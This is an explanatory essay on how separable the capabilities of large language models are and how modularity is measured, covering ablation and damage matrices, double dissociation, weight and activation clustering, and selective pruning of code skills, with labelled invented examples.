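# How separable the capabilities of large language models are, and how modularity is measured

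## What it would mean for two abilities to be separate

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, to improve these predictions. A model that predicts well enough can also write a working program, translate a letter, add two numbers or critique a sonnet. Nobody assigns these abilities to particular parts of the network, but training may still separate them, in which case an engineer could remove the model's ability to program without affecting its ability to critique poetry. The abilities may instead all depend on the same general-purpose machinery, so that damaging one would damage the others.

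Researchers use *modularity* to mean organisation into parts that each do distinct work. The claim can concern the network's wiring (structural modularity) or what its parts do (functional modularity). *Separability* is the degree to which someone can remove one capability from a model while keeping another. Code generation and poetry critique are a useful test pair because they look very different, yet both require the model to read a request in English and produce a long, ordered answer.

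A *capability* is something a model can do across many inputs. Researchers measure it indirectly, through *tasks*, each a concrete dataset with a score. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) includes seven tasks on code and algorithms, in which the model predicts what a short Python function will output, sorts numbers or continues a sequence. These tasks provide decent evidence about reading code but weaker evidence about writing it. Poetry critique is even harder to measure because it has no answer key, so the score has to come from a judge or a proxy, such as choosing the better of two critiques. A model can also pass a single benchmark by relying on shallow word patterns. A finding about two tasks therefore applies to two capabilities only if it holds across several tasks for each.

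### The parts that a test can switch off

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and at each position in the text a long list of numbers, a vector, travels up through the stack. This running vector is the *residual stream*. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and both change the stream only by adding to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update in two steps, leaving out the rescaling that real models also apply:

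x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + FeedForward(x_mid)

The final vector is thus the sum of one contribution from the input and one from each component along the way, so it makes sense to ask what the model would do if one contribution were missing.

An *attention head* moves information between positions. For each position, it scores that position and every earlier one, mixes their vectors according to the scores, transforms the mix and adds the result to the stream. One pair of weight matrices determines which positions the head takes information from, and another pair determines what information it takes. In a program, a head might copy a variable's value from the line that sets it to the line that uses it.

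The feed-forward block processes each position separately and is made up of *neurons*. A neuron has a vector of incoming weights, k, and a vector of outgoing weights, v. Its activation is s = σ(x_mid · k), where σ is a non-linear function, and it adds s times v to the stream. Roughly, the neuron detects a pattern and adds a fixed vector in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present. Many recent models also have gating weights, which complicate the formula but don't change this description much.

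A test can also target units smaller or larger than a neuron. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argue for testing single weights, the smallest unit, because two functions can pass through the same neuron but reach it through different weights, so that the neuron does little more than pass signals along. Some models also contain larger units called *experts*, whole feed-forward blocks that a routing mechanism switches on for only some tokens (words or fragments of words).

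Whether two abilities count as separate can depend on the unit being compared. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) point out in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that the claim that individual neurons are not specialised is often conflated with the claim that the network's computation is not modular. Two abilities might share every neuron and still use different directions in activation space.

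### Ablation and the damage matrix

*Ablation* means switching units off, or replacing their activations, and then looking at what the model can no longer do. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, give a simple case: if setting one neuron's activation to zero leaves a model unable to name a country's capital, the neuron played a part in recalling capitals. (Zero is the crudest replacement value, and can do harm of its own because the rest of the network seldom meets it.)

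For two abilities the procedure has a few more steps. The researcher finds the units that matter most for code, removes them, and scores the model on both code and poetry. Then the researcher restores the model and does the same with the units that matter most for poetry. The losses fill a *damage matrix*, whose rows are the task whose units the researcher removed and whose columns are the loss on each task:

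loss(i, j) = accuracy on task j before − accuracy on task j after removing the units for task i

The table also needs a row for a *matched random control*, in which the researcher removes the same number of randomly chosen units. Without this control, a large drop in performance may only show that removing that many units breaks the network, whichever units they are.

### Three hypotheses and what they predict

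Suppose a model scores 80% on both a code task and a poetry task. The figures in the following tables are invented and show accuracy lost, in percentage points.

If code and poetry use distinct parameters, each removal hurts its own task and hardly touches the other:

| Distinct parameters (invented) | Loss on code | Loss on poetry |
|---|---|---|
| Remove code units | 60 | 2 |
| Remove poetry units | 3 | 55 |
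| Remove random units | 2 | 2 |

If both draw on one shared substrate, the two lists of important units are nearly the same list, and it hardly matters which one the researcher removes:

| One shared substrate (invented) | Loss on code | Loss on poetry |
|---|---|---|
| Remove code units | 58 | 52 |
| Remove poetry units | 50 | 56 |
| Remove random units | 2 | 2 |

Abilities could also be spread across so many units that no small set of units matters much to any of them. Every entry would then be close to the corresponding value in the random row.

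The remaining possibility is a shared core with specialised parts attached. Both abilities might use the same machinery for reading the prompt and keeping track of what the text has said so far, with separate additions for Python syntax and for metre:

| Shared core, specialised parts (invented) | Loss on code | Loss on poetry |
|---|---|---|
| Remove code units | 60 | 25 |
| Remove poetry units | 22 | 55 |
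| Remove random units | 2 | 2 |

Real results are seldom this clean, and intermediate values off the diagonal may also arise because the selection is noisy and includes some poetry units by mistake. It can help to remove only the units that appear on both lists, then only those that appear on one. If the two tasks share a core, removing the common units should severely impair both tasks, while removing the code-only units should impair only code.

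How the researcher picks the units matters at least as much. Many methods rank units by how much *more* they matter for code than for poetry. Such a ranking leaves out the shared core, because the core matters for both. The result will look like the table for distinct parameters even when the two abilities share a large core and each has only a small part of its own.

The same caution applies to one of the strongest recent results. Han and colleagues took 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, found the 0.1% of feed-forward neurons that mattered most for each, and disabled them in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the tested task came from the same domain as the task whose neurons were disabled, and by 2.5 points when it came from a different domain. This pattern resembles the matrix for distinct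 parameters, but the method can miss neurons that tasks share. It scores a neuron by how much its activation changes between two nearly identical problems, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so a neuron that does the same work on both scores zero even if the model needs it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that specialised parts exist, but little evidence about the size of any shared part. It also grouped code with arithmetic and logic under formal reasoning, and included no tasks involving poetry.

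### Where the question comes from

The logic of the damage matrix comes from neuropsychology, which draws inferences about the healthy mind from what patients lose and keep after brain injury. Its application to language models owes much to *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023). The paper distinguishes *formal linguistic competence*, getting the form of a language right, from *functional linguistic competence*, using language to do things in the world, which takes reasoning, knowledge and social sense. In people the two are separable. Brain imaging shows a network of areas that responds when people hear, read or produce sentences but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language, can still play chess and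 solve arithmetic problems. Mahowald and colleagues proposed that models which use language as people do may need a similar division, which engineers could build in (architectural modularity) or which might arise in training (emergent modularity). When they wrote, reasoning was a conspicuous weakness of language models. The gap between formal and functional competence has since narrowed a great deal, but that does not show whether the division exists inside the models.

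### Why one dissociation is not enough

Suppose that removing some set of units from a model ruins its ability to critique poetry but spares its ability to code. This is a *single dissociation*, and it doesn't show that the units are specific to poetry critique. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) makes the comparison with a damaged knee. Someone with the injury may be able to walk but not run, because both use the knee but running puts more strain on it. Poetry critique might likewise be the more fragile task, the first to fail when the model loses capacity of any kind.

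A *double dissociation* answers this worry. Removing one set of units harms poetry but not code, and removing another set does the reverse. If poetry were just the more fragile of the two, the second result should not occur. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), traces the idea to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term in 1955, and illustrates it with two well-known patients. After surgery on both temporal lobes, HM could repeat back a string of digits normally but could not commit new events to long-term memory. His case alone fitted the theory of the day, in which memories had to pass through a short-term store to reach the long-term one, so long-term memory depended on more components. But that theory could not explain the case of KF, who after a head injury could recall only the first of two digits yet learned new material at a normal rate.

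Two tasks that depend on a single system can appear to show a double dissociation if they respond differently to the amount of damage. Suppose that code withstands light damage and then collapses, while poetry declines steadily. Light damage might lower the code score by 2 points and the poetry score by 20, while heavy damage might lower them by 60 and 40 (these figures are also invented). One removal hurts poetry more and the other hurts code more, but the heavier damage is worse for both tasks. Davies, following the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, concludes that the comparison that matters is within each task. Removing the code units must hurt code more than removing the poetry units does, and the reverse must hold for poetry.

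Even a matrix that passes this test does not prove that two abilities are separate. Two systems that overlap heavily can still dissociate if each has some part of its own. Code and poetry could also dissociate if both used the same two modules, as long as code depended more on one and poetry on the other. Double dissociations can even occur in networks without modules. Malharin and colleagues trained ten small networks to map the spelling of 80 words to their meanings, made ten copies of each, and deleted between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. When they deleted connections from spelling to meaning, most of the damaged networks did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete ones. Traditionally, one patient of each kind is enough for a double dissociation, so these results qualify even though the damage was random and confined to a single set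 of connections.

This is less of a problem in studying language models than in studying patients. A neuropsychologist can only study the injuries that patients happen to have, but a researcher with a model can restore it, delete another random set, and repeat this a few hundred times to see how lopsided the losses get by chance. A double dissociation far outside that range is strong evidence of separate parts, though Davies is right that this is always an inference to the best explanation rather than a deduction.

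### Active, necessary, sufficient

Three kinds of finding tend to travel under the phrase "these units do code".

The weakest claim is that the units are *active during* code. Researchers call a unit *selective* if it responds more to one task than to others. This is a correlation, and most brain imaging shows only correlations. Training a small classifier to recover some fact from a model's activations also shows only a correlation, since the model may never use that fact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes the many such findings from 2016 to 2019 and warns that the presence of information in a network supports only limited conclusions.

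Ablation tests whether units are *necessary*. If the model fails at code without them, it needed them, at least in its present state. A null result is harder to interpret, because other parts of the network can sometimes take over. Necessary units also need not be specific to code, since the units that process the prompt are necessary for every task.

To show that units are *sufficient*, the researcher does the opposite and disables everything except them. Hanna and colleagues use this test on *circuits*, small sub-networks of heads and feed-forward blocks with the connections between them. They score a circuit by its faithfulness:

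F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

Here m is the whole model's performance on the task, m_C is its performance when only the circuit works normally, and m_0 is its performance when no part of the model does. A circuit with F = 1 reproduces the model's behaviour on the task, and Hanna and colleagues accepted circuits with F of at least 0.85. In the matrix for a shared core, the specialised code units are necessary for code but far from sufficient.

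### Four properties that need not go together

Calling a network "modular" can imply several properties. *Specialisation* means that different functions use different units. *Reuse* means that the same function uses the same units wherever the model needs it. Csordás and colleagues treat both as matters of degree, and one of their experiments shows that a network can be highly specialised with little reuse. They trained a small recurrent network to do two additions at once, a + b and c + d. Removing the weights it needed for the first sum cut accuracy on that sum to 2% and left the second at 100%, and removing the weights for the second had nearly the opposite effect. This is a very clean double dissociation, in which each removal impairs one task and largely spares the other, even though both tasks are addition. Such a result therefore shows that two tasks rely on different units, but not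 whether the tasks differ in kind.

*Self-sufficiency* means that the units can do their job without the rest of the network. Testing for it can also give a different result from testing for specialisation. Across five models and ten tasks, Hanna and colleagues found that circuits for grammar-like tasks overlapped little with circuits for reasoning or factual recall, but hardly more with each other. The median share of connections in common was 0.15 for pairs of grammar-like tasks and 0.11 for mixed pairs, which is almost no sign of a language module. Running the circuits alone gave some sign of one, because a circuit for one grammar-like task did better on other grammar-like tasks than on the rest.

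*Locality* means that the units lie near one another. Brain imaging depends on it, because a scanner averages over small volumes of tissue and would miss specialised cells scattered evenly through the cortex. A transformer has no physical layout, so its units can be near each other only by being in the same layer or strongly connected. Specialised units need not be near each other in either sense. In the models that Han and colleagues studied, the neurons for all four domains were most common in the same middle-to-late layers, though the four sets of neurons were largely distinct.

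## Tests of structure: clusters in weights and activations

A network's weights record how strongly its neurons connect to one another, so researchers can look for modules in the weights before choosing any tasks. They treat the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as edges, and search for groups of neurons with strong edges inside the group and weak edges leaving it. If code and poetry critique used separate parts of the network, this search might detect the separation. Researchers would still have to find out what each group does, because the search doesn't label them.

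Most of the early work used small image classifiers. Its results are now mainly of historical interest, but later work on language models adopted its measures and controls and shared some of its problems.

### Scoring a split

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, built their graphs from simple layered networks. Two neurons in adjacent layers get an edge whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them, so a weight of −2 counts as much as a weight of 2. The *degree* of a neuron is the total strength of its edges, and the *volume* of a group is the sum of its neurons' degrees. The *normalised cut*, or n-cut, of a split into k groups is

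n-cut = Σ (strength of edges leaving group i) / (volume of group i)

Each term is the share of a group's connection strength that leaves the group, so n-cut divided by k is the average share. Lower values mean better-separated groups. Dividing by volume avoids favoring a group of one weakly connected neuron, which would minimize the total strength of the cut edges. Under n-cut, a lone neuron contributes 1, the worst possible value, because all of its edges leave the group.

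*Newman's modularity*, Q, is a measure from network science that compares a split with chance:

Q = Σ (e_i − a_i²)

Here e_i is the share of all edge strength that lies inside group i, and a_i is the group's share of the total volume. The term a_i² is roughly the share of edge strength expected inside the group in a random graph with the same node degrees. Putting all the nodes in one group gives Q = 0, and higher values mean more modular wiring.

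A graph of six nodes shows how both measures work. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle with edges of strength 3, nodes 4, 5 and 6 form another, and a single edge of strength 1 joins node 3 to node 4. Nodes 3 and 4 have degree 7, and the other four have degree 6. The degrees add up to 38, and the total edge strength is 19.

Splitting the graph into its two triangles gives each group a volume of 19, of which 1 comes from connections to the other group. The n-cut is 1/19 + 1/19 = 2/19, or about 0.11. Each triangle contains 9/19 of the total edge strength and has half the total volume, so Q = 2 × (9/19 − 1/4), or about 0.45.

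A bad split puts nodes 1, 2 and 5 in one group and nodes 3, 4 and 6 in the other. It cuts four edges of strength 3 each, and the groups' volumes are 18 and 20, so the n-cut is 12/18 + 12/20, or about 1.27.

| Split | n-cut | Average share of strength leaving a group | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 | 0.11 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 1, 2, 5 and 3, 4, 6 | 1.27 | 63% | −0.13 |

A network with thousands of neurons has too many possible splits to try them all, so Filan and colleagues used *spectral clustering*, which finds a good split approximately. The algorithm computes k lists, each with one number per node, chosen so that strongly connected nodes get similar numbers. (The lists are the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues of a matrix called the normalised Laplacian.) Each node then has k coordinates, and k-means, a standard clustering method, groups the nodes that lie close together.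 In the six-node graph, the first list gives every node the same number, so it doesn't help separate them. The second is roughly 1, 1, 0.82, −0.82, −1, −1, with positive numbers for one triangle and negative numbers for the other.

### What the wiring of image classifiers showed

Any graph can be split into clusters, and a network with a few large weights will look clustered by accident. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered each shuffled copy as well. Each copy has the same weights in different places, so if the trained network is more clustered than its copies, the difference comes from how training arranged the weights.

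The researchers' networks were usually more clusterable than their shuffled copies. In one set of experiments, the researchers trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, pruned away 90% of the weights, and split the neurons into ten groups. All ten networks had a lower n-cut than every one of 320 shuffled copies. Networks trained with *dropout*, which switches off random neurons during training, were even more clusterable, with an average n-cut of 6.69 against 7.42 for their copies. The statistical evidence is strong, but the effect is small. An n-cut of 6.69 over ten groups means that about 67% of a typical group's connection strength leaves the group, compared with 74% in the shuffled copies. When the researchers split the neurons into two groups instead of ten, they found no significant clustering.

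Pruning lowered the n-cut of these simple networks, but it also lowers the n-cut of their shuffled copies, because sparse graphs are easier to cut. Pruning gave small convolutional networks, which are designed for images, no advantage over their shuffled copies. Larger networks trained on ImageNet photographs were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network work independently. They tested this with "halves" datasets, in which each input is two images side by side. In one version, both images belong to the same class, and the network has to name it. In the other, the classes are random, and the network has to give the last digit of the sum of the two class numbers, so it must recognise each half before combining them. Networks trained on the second version were more clusterable relative to their shuffled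 copies, which gives the hypothesis some support, but their n-cut was no lower. The results were ambiguous when the researchers mixed two datasets so that each input came from one or the other. Code and poetry in a language model's training data are more like this mixture, since few documents require the model to handle both at once.

### Do the clusters do anything?

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) examined what the clusters do. They divided each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer. They called a piece *important* if switching it off lowered accuracy more than switching off the random sets did. They called it *coherent* if its neurons seemed to serve a common purpose, which they measured in several ways. One was a lesion test, which counted a piece as specific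 to certain classes if switching it off greatly lowered accuracy on those classes but not on others. They also constructed an image to excite the whole piece as strongly as possible, reasoning that a single image can do this only if the neurons detect related features.

More clusters than expected were unusually important, although the typical cluster often wasn't. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, removing a cluster did less damage on average than removing its random controls. The clusters were fairly reliably coherent in the features they detected, but almost never in the classes they served. On average, removing a cluster produced a smaller gap between the worst-hit and least-hit class than removing random neurons did. This lesion test by class is the closest of these measures to a damage matrix, so the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to identify separate capabilities from a network's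 weights.

A related experiment suggests why the results for features and classes differed. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) grouped the neurons of small networks by maximising Q, using similarity of function instead of connection strength. Similarity was either "upstream", meaning that two neurons respond alike to changes in the input, or "downstream", meaning that they affect the output alike. Different upstream measures mostly produced similar groups, as did different downstream measures, but upstream groups had little in common with downstream ones. Neurons that are active together may therefore contribute to different outputs, so clustering activations cannot replace ablation.

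Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built modular wiring into a network and checked whether specialisation followed. The network had two modules of 25 neurons, and each module received one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the two digits, depending on whether their sum was odd or even. To solve the task, each module needed only to recognise its own digit and could send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

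The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that actually existed. For this network, as Béna and Goodman derive,

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

so Q runs from 0, when every connection exists, to a maximum of 0.5. A value of 0.4 sounds very modular, but it corresponds to p = 1/9, which still leaves about 70 connections in each direction for a message of one bit.

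Béna and Goodman measured specialisation by training a classifier to read each digit from a module's state, by switching modules off, and by checking how far a module's state depended on each digit. All three measures stayed low even when Q was above 0.4, and rose sharply only close to the maximum. Specialisation was also weaker when both modules received both digits, and then appeared mainly when each module was too small to recognise both digits alone. A transformer resembles this shared-input arrangement because all its layers read the same stream, but a toy network with 50 neurons is weak evidence about a model with billions of weights.

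### Why the graph breaks down in a transformer

In the image classifiers above, a neuron connects only to the layers next to its own. A transformer's neuron adds its outgoing vector v to the residual stream, and every later component reads that stream. Leaving out the rescaling that happens on the way, the direct connection from neuron i to a later neuron j has strength

v_i · k_j

where k_j is the later neuron's incoming vector. This product is almost never exactly zero, so nearly every neuron connects to nearly every neuron in all later layers. A model with half a million feed-forward neurons would have over a hundred billion such edges. Most are weak, but together they may carry a good deal, and there is no obvious threshold below which to ignore them.

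Attention is even harder to represent as a graph, because the positions that a head links depend on the text. A head that links line 3 to line 10 of one program may link different lines in the next, so no single edge represents what it does. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a 2022 project in a training programme for alignment researchers, abandoned graph measures partly because there is no good way to decide how large the graph should be when the computation grows with input length.

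The project also considered looking for a bottleneck. If one module finishes its work and passes a summary to the next, relatively few independent numbers should carry all the information at that point in the network. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, can find such bottlenecks in some networks. In a transformer, however, the residual stream carries the input forward alongside everything the layers add, so the whole model may have no bottleneck even if its parts produce compact summaries.

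The project then fed ten texts (four news articles, three machine-learning papers and three pieces of code) to two of Meta's OPT models, with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and compared the activation vectors in each layer. In some layers, texts of the same kind produced similar vectors, most visibly the papers and some of the code. The news articles hardly resembled each other. With only ten texts, some of this similarity may just reflect shared vocabulary, and the project found no strong evidence for or against modularity. It proposed a good test, which is to remove everything except the parts responsible for code, give the model a passage of Shakespeare, and see whether it continues in code.

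### Grouping neurons into experts

One way around the problem is to compare neurons within a single feed-forward block. These neurons have no direct edges between them, but they all receive the same input vector, so two neurons with similar incoming weights tend to respond to the same inputs. Running k-means on the incoming weights groups similar neurons together. The algorithm places several centres, assigns each neuron to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its neurons, and repeats until the groups stop changing. A balanced version keeps the groups the same size. Researchers call this grouping *MoEfication* because it makes an ordinary block look like a mixture of experts.

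Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, used MoEfication to group the neurons of T5, an older language model from Google. They left the model unchanged and used the groups only as labels. They also compared T5 with Switch Transformer, a similar model with experts built in from the start.

They tested 576 narrow abilities of three types: telling apart two senses of a word, recognising true statements of a given kind, and language tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. For each ability they found the 1% of neurons in a layer whose activations best predicted the right answer. If an expert held far more of these neurons than chance would allow, they called it a *functional expert*. They repeated the count with random groups of the same size:

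| Type of ability | Functional experts in T5 | With random groups |
|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 34% | 25% |
| Factual knowledge | 21% | 6% |
| Language tasks | 12% | 0.7% |

Word senses have the most functional experts (first column), but random groups do nearly as well, perhaps because the same neurons predict many different word senses. The evidence for real grouping is much stronger for language tasks, even though they have the fewest functional experts.

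Neurons that predict an answer may not help produce it, so Zhang and colleagues also disturbed the experts. They ranked the experts in T5's last four layers by how well their neurons predicted the answers on four language tasks, then added random noise to the activations of the highest-ranked. Disturbing 10% of the experts in those layers, about 3% of all the experts in the model, cut average accuracy by nearly 30%, to the level of guessing. When they disturbed more than about 6%, disturbing whole experts lowered accuracy more than disturbing the same number of individually selected neurons, which suggests that the neurons in an expert work together.

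This is good evidence that the experts matter, but it provides little evidence about separability. The researchers chose the experts by their total score on four tasks, and the noise also harmed performance on five other datasets that weren't used to choose them. This fills in one row of the damage matrix. A general-purpose core in the last few layers would have produced much the same result, and ruling that out would have required a double dissociation between language tasks and, say, factual knowledge.

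The last four layers of Switch Transformer were restricted to either functional or non-functional experts, and the model was then trained further on each task. The average score was 74.5 with only the functional experts, 72.8 with only the non-functional experts, and 73.2 with no restriction. The differences are in the expected direction but small, and further training lets the remaining experts learn some of what the missing ones did.

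Zhang and colleagues also ranked the experts in both models by how well they predicted each ability, and tracked how much the rankings changed between saved copies of the model during training. The rankings had largely settled after about 15% of training, while rankings of individual neurons took until about 75%. Rankings of random groups of neurons also settled more slowly than those of the experts, so the gap is probably not just due to averages over many neurons being steadier than single neurons. This suggests that groups of neurons take on their roles early in training, and that the details take much longer to settle. For T5, though, the researchers took the groups from the finished model and traced them back through training, so they already knew that these groups would form.

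### Communities of weight matrices

Each expert in T5 was within a single layer, but a capability such as writing code presumably needs many layers. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) looked for groups of whole weight matrices that span the entire model. Each layer has seven of these matrices, four in the attention block and three in the feed-forward block. They studied Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna, three related models with about 7 billion parameters each.

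They started from 174 sets of multiple-choice questions. For each set they estimated how much every weight affected the model's performance on it, deleted the weights that mattered least, and recorded what remained. This gave 174 pruned versions of each model. The importance of a matrix to a dataset was

importance = (1 − |change in accuracy|) × (share of the matrix's weights that survived)

The researchers separately asked ChatGPT which mental skills, such as planning or working memory, each question required. They combined the two tables to get a score for each pair of skill and matrix. They used these scores to build a graph of skills, with strong edges between skills that depend on the same matrices, and a graph of matrices, with strong edges between matrices that serve the same skills. They then ran the Louvain algorithm, which searches for the groups that maximise Q.

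Groups appeared, but the groups of skills did not match the categories cognitive scientists use, such as memory or language. The match stayed between −0.05 and 0.08 at every level of pruning, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The groups of matrices did, however, differ in their mix of skills more than expected by chance.

Bhandari and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on datasets that matched a group's skills. They updated either the matrices in that group, an equal number of randomly chosen matrices, or all the matrices. Updating the matching group changed the weights most, but it gave no clear gain in accuracy over updating the random matrices. Updating all the matrices gave the highest accuracy. They concluded that skills in these models are only weakly localised.

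The fine-tuning result shows only that a model can *learn* about equally well through many different parts, which is unsurprising when they all write to one stream. An ability the model already has could still depend on a small set of neurons. The study's graph also treats whole matrices as units, so if code and poetry used entirely different neurons in the same feed-forward block, it would show them as sharing everything. The data make skills even harder to separate, because every dataset is multiple-choice and many of the questions require several skills at once. The study is reasonable evidence against large, distinct regions for "memory" or "language" in these models, but it provides almost no evidence about separability at the level of neurons.

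### Finding modules without labels

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models*, combine fine units with a search across all layers. Their method needs no list of skills. It starts from a large table with one row per feed-forward neuron and one column per text, where each entry is the neuron's average activation on that text. The method then sorts neurons and texts into K groups at the same time, so that each group of neurons is especially active on its own group of texts. The score it maximises is

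L = ξ × B

where ξ is the average activation over all pairs of a neuron and a text in the same group. B measures how evenly sized the groups are, and plays the same part as dividing by volume in n-cut: without it, the best answer might be one huge group and several tiny ones. The algorithm moves each neuron in turn to whichever group raises L the most, does the same for each text, and repeats until nothing moves.

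Yu and colleagues applied this to three Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They named the groups by having language models summarise the texts that activated each one most. Programming, mathematics and writing appeared whether they asked for 10, 15 or 20 groups. In the 3-billion-parameter model, going from 10 to 20 groups split algorithmic programming into more specialised groups, including debugging and systems programming, and split general writing into creative, formal and professional writing. To check that the groups carried information, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict each text's category from its average activation in each group. With 15 groups in the largest model, the classifier was right 82% of the time, against 79% for groups from ordinary k-means.

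Of the clustering results, this one comes closest to the pair of code and poetry critique, since it puts programming and creative writing in different groups of neurons. But the method assigns every neuron to exactly one group, so it would return separate groups even for a model whose neurons were nearly all shared. Yu and colleagues treat the assignment as a simplification that records a neuron's *main* function. Their heatmap shows each group of neurons activating mostly for its own texts, but this evidence is less independent than it looks, because the algorithm maximises that pattern.

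The way the method scales activations hides shared neurons as well. Before clustering, it converts each neuron's activations to z-scores, which measure how far each value lies from that neuron's own average, in units of that neuron's own spread. Take two invented neurons and four texts, two of code and two of poetry:

| | Code 1 | Code 2 | Poem 1 | Poem 2 | z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron that fires only on poems | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
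| Neuron that fires on everything | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.2 | 9.2 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |

After scaling, the two neurons are identical, and both would fall in the poetry group. But removing the second neuron might harm code as much as poetry. Such a perfect match is unlikely in practice because real activations vary more from text to text, but scaling still discards how active a neuron is overall. Yu and colleagues' main experiments measure only activity, so they don't show how many neurons in the programming group are of each kind. To find out, researchers would have to switch the group off and score the model on both code and writing.

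## Selective pruning: removing code and keeping other text

In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) ran a test of this kind for code, although they chose neurons one by one instead of in groups. They wanted a way for developers to remove a dangerous skill from a model without damaging its other skills, and used code as a stand-in because it is plentiful and harmless to experiment with. Ordinary pruning removes the parts that contribute least to a model, so that it takes less compute to run. *Selective pruning* removes the parts that matter more for one task than for another, so that the model gets much worse at the first task and, ideally, hardly any worse at the second.

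The method needs two datasets. The *forget* dataset represents the skill to remove, in this case programs from GitHub in many languages. The *retain* dataset represents everything else, in this case the Pile, a large mixed collection that includes books, scientific papers, court opinions and chat logs. About 10% of the Pile is code, so Pochinkov and Schoots left out the text labelled as coming from GitHub, though some code remained. They then repeated four steps:

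1. Run the model on both datasets, with a sample of about 100,000 next-token predictions, and record how active each neuron is.
2. Work out each neuron's importance for each dataset, and divide its importance for code by its importance for general text.
3. Delete the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest ratios by setting their weights to zero.
4. Measure the model's accuracy on both datasets, then return to step 1 with the damaged model.

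After 50 rounds no feed-forward neurons are left. The method recalculates the ratios each round because other neurons may take over the function of deleted ones. On OPT-1.3B, deleting the same number of neurons all at once did about as well at light levels of pruning. At heavy levels it behaved oddly, with accuracy on code sometimes rising as more "code neurons" were deleted.

### Scoring a neuron

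Pochinkov and Schoots noticed that most neurons are at or near zero most of the time, and assumed that a neuron contributes information when it departs from zero. They tried four measures of importance. With z for a neuron's activation on one token, z̄ for its average activation, and N for the number of tokens, these are

I_freq = (number of tokens with z > 0) / N

I_abs = Σ|z| / N

I_rms = √(Σz² / N)

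I_std = √(Σ(z − z̄)² / N)

The score that decides which neurons go first is

score = I(forget) / (I(retain) + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Take an invented neuron with activations of 0, 2, 0 and 6 on four tokens of code, and 0, 0, 0 and 2 on four tokens of ordinary text:

| Measure | Importance for code | Importance for text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I_freq | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
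| I_abs | 2.00 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| I_rms | 3.16 | 1.00 | 3.2 |
| I_std | 2.45 | 0.87 | 2.8 |

All four measures identify this as a code neuron, but to different degrees, so they can rank neurons differently. I_abs, the average size of the activation, worked most reliably across models, and most of the results below use it.

These formulas measure selectivity without using the model's answers, so only the deletion in step 3 tests whether the model needs a neuron. Like other rankings that compare two tasks, the ratio can also miss neurons that both tasks need. A neuron with an average activation of 10 on code and 8 on text scores only 1.25, so it may remain after many rounds even if performance on both tasks would collapse without it.

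### The pruning curve and the separability percentage

Each round of pruning gives one point on a curve, with accuracy on code on the horizontal axis and accuracy on general text on the vertical axis, both as fractions of the intact model's accuracy. The curve starts in the top right corner with the intact model and ends near the bottom left with the fully pruned one. It is a straight diagonal if pruning damages both tasks equally, but runs left along the top before falling if pruning reduces accuracy on code first.

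The first experiments with the method, in 2023, reduced each curve to one number. They took the area under the curve, scaled so that the diagonal has an area of 1 and the largest possible area is 2, and computed

separability = 100 × |1 − area|

Suppose the curve has a single point between the two corners, where the model keeps 20% of its accuracy on code and 80% of its accuracy on text. The area under the two straight lines is 0.08 + 0.72 = 0.80. Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives 0.6, so the separability is 60%.

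By this measure, code and general text were about 65–75% separable in Meta's larger OPT and Galactica models and about 45–65% separable in the smaller ones. Python was much harder to separate from code in general, at 20–35% in the larger models and at most about 20% in the smaller ones. Some of that difficulty arises because the general code collection includes Python. But Python would probably be harder to separate anyway, since it shares a great deal with other programming languages.

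A score such as "70% separable" depends on both the model and the pruning method. A better way of choosing neurons would raise it, so it is at best a rough lower limit on how separable the tasks are. The score also uses the diagonal as its baseline, but random pruning need not follow the diagonal. If code is more fragile than ordinary text, deleting neurons at random will bend the curve too. Pochinkov and Schoots found that random pruning produced a different gap depending on which of the two tasks they were trying to keep. A fairer score would measure the distance from the random pruning curve.

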